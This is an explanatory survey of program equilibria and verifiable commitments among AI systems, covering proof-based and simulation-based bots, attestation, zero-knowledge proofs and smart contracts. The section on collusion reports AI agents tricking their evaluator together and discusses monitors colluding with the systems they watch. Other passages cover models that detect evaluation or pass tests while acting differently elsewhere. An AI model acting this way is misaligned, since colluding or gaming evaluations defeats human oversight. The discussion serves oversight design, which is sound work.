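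FairBots can cooperate with each other even if they are written in different languages or use somewhat different axioms. They also cooperate with CooperateBot, which gets them −1 when defecting would get them 0. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and fix it with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

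PrudentBot searches for the second proof in Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. It needs this axiom to prove, for example, that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which requires showing that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

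### Proofs of limited length

The FairBot of 2014 searches proofs of any length, which no physical computer could do. Critch's version searches only proofs up to a limit of about k characters. Later papers call this version DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

With a very small k, two DupocBots find no proofs and defect. Critch proved that they cooperate when k is above some threshold, which required a new version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a proof length that grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k. Suppose the system can prove, for all k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold.

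The argument still works when proof length is limited. The general statement, "p(k) holds for every k above the threshold", has a proof of fixed length. Applying it to a particular k requires writing k down, which takes only as many characters as k has digits, and that number grows with the logarithm of k. The proof a DupocBot needs therefore grows far more slowly than its limit, and fits within that limit for all large enough k.

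The result extends to programs that are not copies. Critch calls a program "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, within a length limit that also grows with the length of the other program's code. Any two G-fair programs cooperate once their limits are high enough. This allows cooperation among far more programs than CliqueBot does, but it still excludes a program whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that program would cooperate.

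It is less clear whether anybody could run these programs. The theorem shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. A program that searches for a proof by trying every string in alphabetical order also needs time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds for any search order, so a program could try the known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two DupocBots with better search methods could cooperate on an ordinary retail computer, and list building them as an open problem. A large neural network would be a harder opponent, since it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output.

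### Cooperating after a simulation

That difficulty is one reason Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prefer to run the other program. They build on εGroundedFairBot, a program from Oesterheld (2019), *Robust program equilibrium*, that avoids the endless loop. With a small probability ε, it cooperates at once without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to εGroundedFairBot's code and does the same.

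Suppose two of these programs meet. The first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first in turn, and so on, but each program in the chain has a probability ε of cooperating immediately and ending it. The probability of at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1, after an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the result of its simulation. Both programs therefore always cooperate, and each player gets −1.

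To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose Player 2 submits some other program, which cooperates with probability c when it faces εGroundedFairBot. Player 1's program then cooperates with probability

x = ε + (1 − ε)c.

With our Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, Player 2 gets −2 if both defect, gains 2 if Player 1 cooperates, and loses 1 by cooperating. Player 2's expected payoff is therefore

−2 + 2x − c = −2 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c.

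If ε is below 1/2, Player 2's expected payoff rises with its probability of cooperating, c, so Player 2 does best with a program that always cooperates, which yields −1. If ε is exactly 1/2, every program yields −1. If ε is above 1/2, Player 2 would gain by defecting, because Player 1's program too often cooperates regardless of what Player 2's program does. Two εGroundedFairBots are therefore in equilibrium if and only if ε is at most 1/2. This limit depends on the game's payoffs.

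The choice of ε involves a trade-off between safety and computing time:

| ε | Average number of simulations when two copies meet | Payoff to a player who submits DefectBot against it | Payoff to its owner against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | −1.98 | −2.01 |
| 0.1 | 9 | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −2.5 |

Unlike FairBot, then, the program is slightly exploitable, although its owner can make the expected loss as small as desired by allowing more simulation. But it needs no proofs and works on programs that nobody can interpret. The derivation also requires the other program to behave the same way in the simulation as in the real game. A program that could tell the two apart would cooperate in the simulation and then defect. In the program game, the other program can't tell them apart, because it receives the same kind of input in both cases.

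Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. He built on this comparison to develop a general method for turning strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for games played only once. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that proof-based and simulation-based programs can form cooperative equilibria with one another, so players don't need to settle on one approach in advance.

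### Which outcomes programs can sustain

Mutual cooperation is one of many outcomes that programs can support. In a result of the kind that game theorists call a folk theorem, Tennenholtz proved that a set of payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold. The players must be able to produce those payoffs by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, and no player may get less than their minimax payoff. This is the worst payoff that the other players can force on a player who knows their strategies and responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is −2, since the other player can defect.

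The proof uses programs similar to CliqueBot. Each program plays its part in the chosen outcome if the other player has submitted the expected text. Otherwise, it punishes the other player by holding them to their minimax payoff, so no player gains by deviating.

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, has a similar result for commitments more generally, including those made by companies in price competition and those in legal contracts. In their model, players can randomise when they choose a commitment device, whereas in Tennenholtz's the programs themselves can randomise, as Critch and colleagues explain. In both models, almost any outcome that is better for each player than their guaranteed minimum can be an equilibrium.

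Robust programs cannot always match this. Cooper and colleagues show that the original εGroundedFairBot method breaks down with three or more players. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. For small ε that is nearly two, so the simulations multiply instead of dying out.

Simulating one randomly chosen player avoids the explosion but loses information that the programs may need. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, all three players get 6 if everyone cooperates. Player 2 gets 11 by defecting alone, and 8 if Player 1 imposes a penalty. Player 2's payoff falls below 6, to 5, only if Player 3 also defects. Player 1 must therefore distinguish a player who defected first from one who is defecting as punishment, and a single simulation does not show which is which.

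Their solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program reads from the sequence how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place. If none have, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it uses shortened sequences to simulate all the programs in the earlier rounds, then responds to the whole history. The simulations end because each one starts from an earlier round than the program that runs it. A simulated program has no information about how many rounds come after its own.

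With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff. Without shared random numbers, Cooper and colleagues prove a comparable theorem only for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects of the players' actions, as in the three-player example. They also prove that, without shared randomness, no simulation-based programs of the kind they consider can reach all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Exactly which payoffs such programs can reach remains an open question.

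The more important limitation is that cooperation is only one of many equilibria the folk theorems allow. Mutual defection is another, and so are some very lopsided bargains. For example, Player 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma might always cooperate while Player 2 cooperates only 60% of the time. Player 1 then gets −1.8 and Player 2 gets −0.6. Since both payoffs exceed −2, suitable programs can make this an equilibrium. In the threat game, programs can sustain both of the original equilibria, the one without a threat and the one in which the Target gives in.

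If players have not agreed on which equilibrium to play, the punishments that sustain each one may also leave them worse off than they would be in any equilibrium. In Chicken, a program that swerves for an exact copy of itself and drives on against everything else forms an equilibrium with its copy, and both players get 0. If the two texts differ by one character, both programs drive on and both players get −10.

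Duclaux and colleagues offer some evidence about which equilibria might emerge. They worked out how eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot, play against one another in a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Everybody cooperates in one group of equilibria and everybody defects in another. The only other equilibrium has mutual cooperation 11 times in 18 and an average payoff of 1.5.

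They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Every population that started from a random mixture of the eight ended in full cooperation. With a larger library of ten programs, 97.5% did. DupocBot was the only program present in every fully cooperative equilibrium. This suggests that cooperation has an advantage when successful programs spread. However, the researchers chose the libraries by hand, and two AI systems that meet once over something important have no such process to guide them. Duclaux and colleagues also caution that cooperation between AI agents may be unwelcome. For example, it is collusion when people have assigned one system to monitor the other.

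### Programs that surprise their designers

The idea of an equilibrium assumes that the players can predict what their programs will do. Critch and colleagues show that this is hard even for programs a few lines long. They compare DupocBot with its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof, within its limit, that the other program will defect. CupodBot seems friendlier because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it, whereas DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate.

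Yet two CupodBots with high limits defect against each other, while two DupocBots cooperate. Löb's theorem again explains why. A proof that both CupodBots will defect would make them defect, so the prediction of defection is self-fulfilling, as the prediction of cooperation is for DupocBots. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do, giving them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% guessed that the programs would defect.

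Changing the limit on proof length can also reverse the outcome. A CupodBot with a limit of 10 characters cooperates with DefectBot, because it can't prove in so few characters that DefectBot defects. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects. More computing power makes CupodBot better at protecting itself from DefectBot, but worse at cooperating with its own copy.

Self-fulfilling cooperation is possible even when neither program is certain to cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that looks for a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. If the limits on their proof searches are large enough and q is at least 0.5, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is at least 90% when q is 0.95. Another variant looks for a proof of the weaker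 statement that if it cooperates, the other program will too. Two programs of this kind cooperate with each other, although a stand-off looks certain, and they also cooperate with DupocBot.

Critch and colleagues also draw a lesson for human institutions. Two organisations resemble CupodBots if they cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict betrayal. If they became transparent to each other, this could create a self-fulfilling expectation of defection. The researchers suggest that such organisations become transparent only after adopting rules under which they cooperate once they know the other side will. The analogy is loose, since organisations do not reason by formal proof.

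Critch and colleagues left ten problems open, including what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. They conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Symmetry suggests that the two programs, as mirror images, should take opposite actions. If they do, DupocBot must be the one that defects, because it never cooperates with a defector. But this argument had a gap, because exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not exchange them in the system that checks the proofs.

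Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by designing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It consists of Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Exchanging the actions everywhere in both programs' code therefore leaves the results of their proof searches unchanged and reverses both final actions.

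The exchange turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot, and it reverses both actions. Since the pair is still the same, the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. With our payoffs, DupocBot's owner gets 0 and CupodBot's gets −3. This settles the problem for this proof system, but a system that treats the two actions differently would need another argument.

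Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program verifies every step of a proof. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. Lean checks the agents' proofs, but readers still have to check that the ten basic definitions describe the intended programs.

The work also corrected an error about DIMCID, a program described by Critch and colleagues that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect". They had stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that with a high enough limit it defects against any given program, even though its rule looks like a precaution against exploitation. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the conditional, because a conditional is true whenever its first half is false.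 Such a proof would therefore make DIMCID defect, so by Löb's theorem one exists.

Some outcomes remain unknown because a program may need to prove that another program's search for a proof will fail, which can take a longer proof than the search itself allows. For example, a program might look for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect against its own copy, cooperate if it finds one, and otherwise defect. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. It therefore finds none and defects, but no proof of k characters or fewer can show that it does.

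Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in their main table. The other nine depend on an unsolved question about how long such proofs must be. The same question affects PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues had shown that PrudentBot cooperates with itself when proofs can be of any length. Duclaux and colleagues built a version that limits both of its proof searches to k characters. Whether two copies of this version cooperate or defect depends on whether the proof that a search has failed fits within that limit.

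## How one system could check another's commitment

In a program game, each program reads the code that will play against it. Two real systems would first have to establish that the code they read is the code that will act. Clifton gives the example of two robots that play a single Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons simultaneously. Each robot has read the other's program, and both programs output "cooperate". But if nobody has verified that a robot's program controls its button press, the robot may still press "defect". Clifton calls such mismatches "credibility gaps".

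The button press is only one place where a gap can open. Showing somebody your code is good evidence of a commitment only if five claims are true:

1. The code on show is the real code.
2. That code is what runs on the machine.
3. It does what its owner says it does.
4. It alone controls the action.
5. Nobody will change it while the commitment lasts.

If any of these claims is false, a player who cooperates because of the code may get −3 instead of −1. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some are much easier to support than others.

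### Matching the code to the machine

A cryptographic hash can show that the program a player reveals is the one it committed to earlier. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and it is practically impossible to find a second file that produces the same string. Player 2 can publish the hash of its program before the game and reveal the file later. Player 1 then recomputes the hash to check whether Player 2 has swapped the file. This works as well for ten lines of code as for the weights of a neural network, the billions of numbers that determine its output. But Player 2 could publish the hash of a cooperative program and run a different one.

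Remote attestation addresses this second problem by having hardware sign a statement about which software it is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a feature of some processors that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. When the program starts, the processor hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The other party checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it has inspected.

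According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of this evidence depends on how well the manufacturer built the secure hardware, whether the list of approved hashes is up to date, and how much one trusts the manufacturer's system for vouching for keys. Two AI systems that distrust each other must therefore both trust a chip maker, which could be awkward if they belong to rival states and the chip maker is based in one of them. Researchers broke hardware attestation in 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025), so even a valid signature is not conclusive.

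Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a chip. The owner of a program runs it and attaches a mathematical proof that the output came from that program and a particular input. The proof reveals nothing else about the program, so a system could use one without exposing its weights to a rival. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) divides a language model's calculation into layers and produces a separate proof for each. A chain of hashes links them. For a 12-layer network, the proofs total only about 83 kilobytes. An auditor with little time can check only some layers, but the full guarantee requires checking all of them.

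The party that produces the proof does most of the computation. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) for each token, a word or part of a word, from a 7-billion-parameter model. Another system, used with a 13-billion-parameter model, took 986 seconds to commit to the calculation and 803 seconds to prove it. At the second system's rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to commit to and 19 days to prove.

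*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework that its designers say can handle DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, while keeping proof size and checking time constant. The framework also reuses proofs about the model's weights. Fast checking helps the other party, but the proof may still be slow to produce.

A proof of this kind also covers only one run. A commitment to refuse threats concerns what a system would do if threatened, which may never happen, so even many proofs about runs without threats would not establish it.

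### Predicting what the code will do

Formal verification can prove how a program behaves on every possible input. DupocBot uses a limited form of verification when it searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate. The method suits short programs with precise specifications, but even for twelve small programs, Duclaux and colleagues needed about 20,000 lines of Lean for the pairings alone. Somebody also has to define the property being proved. A proof that a system "never gives in to threats" is only as good as its definition of a threat, and negotiators have long disagreed about which demands count as threats.

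Neural networks are harder to verify because people can't tell from reading billions of weights whether a network would keep a promise, even though those weights determine what it does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal computations produce which behaviours. Duclaux and colleagues expect interpretability tools to help identify features of a model that other agents could use to predict its actions. They present this as future work, and their own programs are far simpler than any language model.

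Nobody can yet read a model's intentions from its weights, so the practical alternative is to test it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes research in which secure hardware backs up "model property cards", signed records of how a model scored for performance, fairness or safety. These cards take much less computation to produce than zero-knowledge proofs. A card can show that a particular model got a particular score, so its owner can't substitute a better-behaved model for the test. It can't show whether the model would behave the same way in a real crisis.

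### Controlling the action, now and later

Clifton suggests that research on physical zero-knowledge proofs may help with the robots. These proofs let an inspector confirm a fact about a physical object without learning its other secrets. He leaves open how well they would work.

Digital actions are easier to tie to a program. If a payment requires a secret key and only the verified program holds that key, only that program can make the payment. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) mentions arrangements of this type, in which secure hardware limits what a language model or its user can do with an account. But controlling one account doesn't control everything else its owner might do. A state could show its rival a program that will never order an attack and keep a second program that will, and the rival would learn nothing about the second by inspecting the first.

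The last claim, that nobody will change the code, is about the future, but most evidence describes a single moment. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the signed measurement covers the software loaded at launch. A program that later reads new instructions or accumulates memories may act differently even though its hash at launch was correct. Its owner may also stop it and start another. Player 1 can ask for a new report just before acting, but Player 2 could still make a change in the short interval between the report and the action.

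If only the verified program holds the key needed for an action, a replacement program cannot take that action. The owner can still break a promise to pay by switching off the machine, but switching it off does not break a promise to withhold payment from an extortionist, because no payment is made. It may therefore be easier for a Target to commit to refusing than for a Threatener to commit to punishing, at least when both use devices of this kind.

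### Committing to forget

Schlegel and Sun propose using secure hardware to let an AI agent commit to forgetting something. People cannot make this commitment because they cannot prove that they have forgotten a secret. The agent could run inside the hardware, with attestation that its code deletes the information afterwards.

They model this ability as a pill called X. A player takes it in view of the others, and it erases the information the player chose in advance but not the memory of taking it. Formally, the pill merges situations that the player could previously tell apart. It doesn't change anyone's payoffs, so it affects the game only through what the player knows and what others expect as a result.

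In one example, the same customer visits a shop on two days. The most he would pay for an item is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, and is the same on both days. A seller who remembers him charges 0.3 on the first day. If he buys, she raises the price to 0.6 on the second day, and otherwise she keeps it at 0.3. The customer foresees this. If he values the item at 0.6, buying on the first day gains him 0.3 and then nothing, while waiting gains him nothing and then 0.3. He therefore buys on the first day only if he values the item at 0.6 or more, and the seller earns on average

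0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45.

A seller who visibly forgets the customer's first visit charges 0.5 each day. The customer has no reason to hide his interest, so he buys on both days half the time, and she earns 0.5 on average. Forgetting replaces a promise not to raise the price, which she would have wanted to break.

The pill would also help people sell information. A buyer wants to inspect a secret before paying for it, but after inspecting it he no longer needs to buy it. With the pill, he could deposit the money, inspect the secret, and then either complete the purchase or forget what he saw and get his money back.

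In another example, a gang extorts money from a different business each day and kills owners who offer little, so that later owners will think the gang is reckless. If only one owner forgets the past, he gains nothing, because the gang still wants to frighten the others. If all the owners forget together and the gang sees them do it, killing no longer builds a reputation. There is then an equilibrium in which every owner offers little and the gang accepts.

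Forgetting can also help someone drive a hard bargain. A buyer who values a rug at $12,000 offers $4,000 to a seller who values it at $2,000 and asks for $10,000. Because either could be stubborn by nature, in the usual equilibrium each pretends to be and waits for the other to give in. Schlegel and Sun construct an equilibrium in which the seller concedes because the buyer, but not the seller, has a pill that lets him keep forgetting how long he has been at the bazaar. This ends the delay at the buyer's price, much as throwing out the steering wheel wins a game of Chicken.

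Schlegel and Sun extend the idea to war. Two countries could each let the other's general inspect their secret weapons, negotiate using what the generals learned, and then have the generals forget it. This would remove one reason for hiding military strength, although the countries would still need a way to enforce the agreement. The examples are theoretical, and they depend on showing that no copy of the information survives elsewhere. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that secure hardware has known weaknesses.

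### Checking large models in 2026

Showing which large model is running now adds fairly little computing overhead. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that Nvidia's secure mode slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion by close to zero. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still described attestation as limited to tasks that fit on a single graphics processor. The August paper on Nvidia's Blackwell processors describes a system that covers several at once. It encrypts the links between them and combines a signed report on the main processor's software with one from the graphics hardware.

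Verifying how someone trained a model is harder. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that the most widely available secure hardware is in ordinary processors, where full-scale training is often impractical. Its method therefore runs the heavy calculation on a fast but untrusted graphics processor and uses the secure processor to recompute randomly chosen parts of it. Such methods matter when an AI system commits itself by changing its goals, because the other side would want to know what the training rewarded as well as which weights it produced.

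Agreements between states would need to cover whole data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 mechanisms for checking compliance, including hardware-backed certificates of what the chips have been running. It also lists open research problems.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that states could probably verify many agreements, even very soon, given substantial political will and some participation by the monitored countries. The difficulties it lists include determining what a chip is doing when its owner wants to conceal its use, and new threats to verification that highly capable AI systems may pose. Because these proposals concern what people do with AI systems, they would give a rival system only indirect evidence about how a particular model will act in a dispute.

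### Acting on partial information

AI systems that meet in the near future will thus probably know only some things about each other. In 2020, Clifton asked how program games could still lead to good outcomes when players have only partial access to each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this situation.

As before, each player submits a program from a fixed set. Each program now receives a belief about the other program, meaning a probability for every program in the set, instead of the other program's code. When a player submits p, the other player's program receives the belief τ(p). With full transparency, τ(p) gives probability 1 to p, and the result is the ordinary program game. With zero transparency, τ(p) is the same for every p. A program's input then contains no information about which program the other player submitted, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action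 in the original game.

Duclaux and colleagues adapt DupocBot to this setting by adding a level of caution, α. The program adds up the probabilities of the possible opponents with which it would cooperate, and it cooperates if the total is at least α. If it is given a 70% probability that its opponent is DupocBot and a 30% probability that it is DefectBot, it cooperates with α = 0.6 and defects with α = 0.8. Unlike the original, this version can cooperate with a defector. If the opponent in this example is DefectBot, the program with α = 0.6 gets −3.

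Partial information helps only if it reveals something about behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has "undetectable deviations" if, for any program the player submits, any belief that program receives and any action the player wants, there is another program that would take that action on receiving that belief and look the same to the opponent. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which players do not randomise have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game.

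Suppose two programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so each player gets −1. Player 1 then switches to a program that defects but that Player 2's program cannot distinguish from the original. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and Player 1 gets 0. Mutual cooperation was therefore not an equilibrium. Likewise, in any game, a player who could gain by changing action in the original game can gain by making that change unobserved.

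If Player 2 knows only how Player 1's program behaved on test inputs, Player 1 can submit a program that passes every test and behaves differently on all other inputs. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter this only if the program cannot distinguish the real interaction from a test. They connect this with the current worry that an AI model may recognise when someone is evaluating it.

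### How much transparency does cooperation need?

To study partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues reused the eight programs and the payoffs from their simulations with fully visible code, but adapted the programs to take beliefs as inputs.

The researchers generated the programs' beliefs about their opponents in two ways. In one, a program received a signal about its opponent's behaviour, which made programs that act alike against most opponents hard to tell apart. In the other, the signal was about the text of the opponent's code, so programs with similar code were easily confused. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a transparency of 0.48 means the signal supplies about 1.44 bits.

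They varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and tried nine levels of caution. For each combination they worked out all the equilibria, then repeated the population simulations. For the six highest levels of caution, the table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution (α) | Signals about behaviour | Signals about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
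| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and signals about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium above the threshold, but no population ended there. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges, where they cycled and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

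More cautious programs needed more transparency to cooperate, and programs that insisted on certainty cooperated only when they could identify their opponent exactly. Less transparency was enough with signals about code when programs were less cautious, and with signals about behaviour when caution was 0.8 or 0.9.

The sharp thresholds depend partly on an assumption about proof length, an open question that also affects PrudentBot. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but cooperative equilibria also appeared in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between. The numbers also come from only eight hand-picked programs in one game. Duclaux and colleagues expect frontier language models to show the same general pattern, but they did not test any.

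### When cooperation is collusion

In most of the literature on program games, more cooperation is a benefit, but Duclaux and colleagues treat it as a danger because people often want AI systems to check one another. In a debate protocol, for example, two systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot errors, and in an oversight protocol, one system monitors another's work. Both protocols fail if the systems collude, which Duclaux and colleagues define as coordinating on an outcome that suits the systems' own preferences but defeats the purpose of the protocol.

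The Prisoner's Dilemma also describes two AI systems that people have asked to report each other's misconduct. Suppose the payoffs are those of the experiments. Each system gets 2 if both stay silent and 0 if both report. If only one reports, it gets 3 and the silent one gets −1. Here "cooperation" means silence, and the people who set up the arrangement are relying on both systems to "defect". Anything that lets the systems make credible conditional commitments, such as "I will stay silent if you do", undermines the arrangement.

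Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to these reports, agents worked together to trick their evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. The reports are evidence that AI agents can act together even when doing so seems to disadvantage them. They are weaker evidence for the theory, since they don't show that the agents cooperated because they could predict one another from their code or weights.

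If transparency does have this effect, designers of monitoring schemes should control what the systems can learn about each other. Hiding the code may not be enough. Duclaux and colleagues mention agents that know only that they come from the same company or family of models, which is still some information. A model monitoring a copy of itself may be able to predict the copy's choices by considering its own. Using a different model as the monitor could reduce this knowledge. Nobody has measured how much large models need to know about each other to collude, but the experiments suggest that a small increase could matter a great deal.

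The same evidence can therefore be desirable or harmful, depending on which parties are involved. Two AI systems that represent rival states might need to inspect each other closely before either could trust a promise of peace. The people in charge of a system and its monitor would want to see as much as possible of both while letting the two see little of each other.

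## Contracts that computers check and enforce

It is hard to tell whether another system will keep a promise by reading its code. A contract can require less knowledge of the system, because it attaches consequences to what the system does. If Player 2 will lose a large enough deposit by defecting, Player 1 can expect it to cooperate without knowing much about how it makes decisions. Someone still has to notice the defection and take the deposit, though a computer can sometimes do both.

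The idea of computer-mediated contracts, which Clifton took up for AI systems, began with the records that computers keep of sales. Varian (2010), in *Computer Mediated Transactions*, starts from the simplest commercial contract, "I will do X if you do Y", which works only if somebody can verify X and Y. Businesses first used computers in their transactions to keep accounts, but the records also let people write contracts about things they could not observe before.

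One of Varian's examples is a rental-car company whose insurance costs depend on accidents, and therefore on how fast its customers drive. Customers would agree to keep to the speed limit in return for a lower fee, but the company can't enforce the agreement because it can't check their speed. A transmitter that records the car's speed makes the agreement enforceable. Varian calls the result a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off, although he notes that customers who like to speed may be worse off.

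Video rental shops went through a similar change. They used to buy tapes for about $65 each, so they bought few, and popular films quickly ran out. In 1998, shops and distributors switched to contracts under which the shop paid $3 to $8 upfront per tape and kept 40% to 60% of the rental income. Distributors could accept this because bar-code scanners and networked cash registers let them monitor the rentals. Varian claims only that better records allow more efficient contracts, and he acknowledges that more information sometimes makes people worse off.

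### Observing, judging and enforcing

A computer can observe what the parties to a contract do, judge whether this breaks the terms, and enforce the consequences. The transmitter in the rental car only observes, so somebody at the company still has to compare the readings with the contract and charge the customer.

Other devices combine all three functions. Varian mentions car dealers who install a "starter interrupt", which stops the car from starting if the buyer misses payments. The system registers that a payment is missing, applies the rule and disables the car. This works because the payment leaves a record, the rule is simple, and the device controls the ignition. A contract requiring a mechanic to work carefully would be much harder to automate, since a computer would have trouble observing the work and judging whether it was careful.

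In the 1990s, the computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed in *Smart Contracts* that contract terms be embedded in hardware and software so that breaking them becomes expensive or impossible. He called the vending machine the "primitive ancestor" of the smart contract because it takes coins and delivers goods without a shopkeeper. The machine needs only enough protection that breaking in costs more than the money inside.

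Szabo's more ambitious example is a car bought on credit. A cryptographic lock lets the owner drive, and if the owner stops paying, control of the keys passes to the bank. The last payment permanently removes the bank's access. The designer also has to provide for exceptions, since the system shouldn't disable a car travelling at 75 miles an hour.

He also explains that online contracts need such mechanisms because nobody can arrest or imprison a person over the Internet, and because it is often unclear which country's courts have jurisdiction. He therefore prefers designs that prevent a breach, or let either side walk away from one with little loss, over designs that punish it later.

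### Deposits instead of courts

Today, a smart contract usually means a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them when coded conditions are met. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, so no single operator can rewrite it. The program can use this record to check whether a payment has arrived. Catalini and Gans (2016) argue in *Some Simple Economics of the Blockchain* that blockchains make it cheaper to verify past transactions and current ownership.

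A creditor who relies on a court has to find the debtor, win a case and collect the money. With an escrow, the person making the promise hands over a deposit at the start, and a third party or a program later returns it or pays it out according to the terms. Someone who breaks the promise can't keep the deposit by ignoring a judgment, because they no longer hold it. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, add that nobody can change a smart contract once it is deployed, so the commitment is as strong as the network's cryptographic security.

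The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how large the deposit must be. Suppose each player deposits an amount t, and the contract gives a player's deposit to the other player if the first one defects. We assume that the payments count in the same units as the payoffs. The game becomes:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | −1, −1 | −3 + t, −t |
| **Player 1: D** | −t, −3 + t | −2, −2 |

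If both players defect, the payments cancel out. If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets −1 by cooperating and −t by defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets −3 + t by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore better whatever Player 2 does, as long as t is more than 1. In general, the payment must exceed both greed and fear, which each equal 1 here.

With t = 1.5, a player who cooperates with a defector ends up with −1.5 instead of −3. The contract therefore compensates the victim as well as deterring the defector. If both players cooperate, they get their deposits back and lose only the use of the money in the meantime.

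The same payment would solve Chicken. A driver who has to pay the other 1.5 for driving on gets −0.5 instead of 1 against a driver who swerves, so swerving is better whatever the other driver does. But the contract needs a way to detect who drove on, and the deposit must be large compared with the gain from breaking the agreement. Such a deposit is easy to arrange when the breach would be a late delivery, but it is hard to see what a state could deposit that would outweigh the gains from conquering its neighbour.

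### Why both sides have to accept

A player could also try to buy cooperation without a joint contract, by making a binding promise such as "I will pay you 2 if you cooperate". Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied games in which every player can make such offers before play begins. They found that even when everybody knows all the payoffs and writing the offers costs nothing, the players may end up with an inefficient outcome, meaning that another outcome would be better for all of them.

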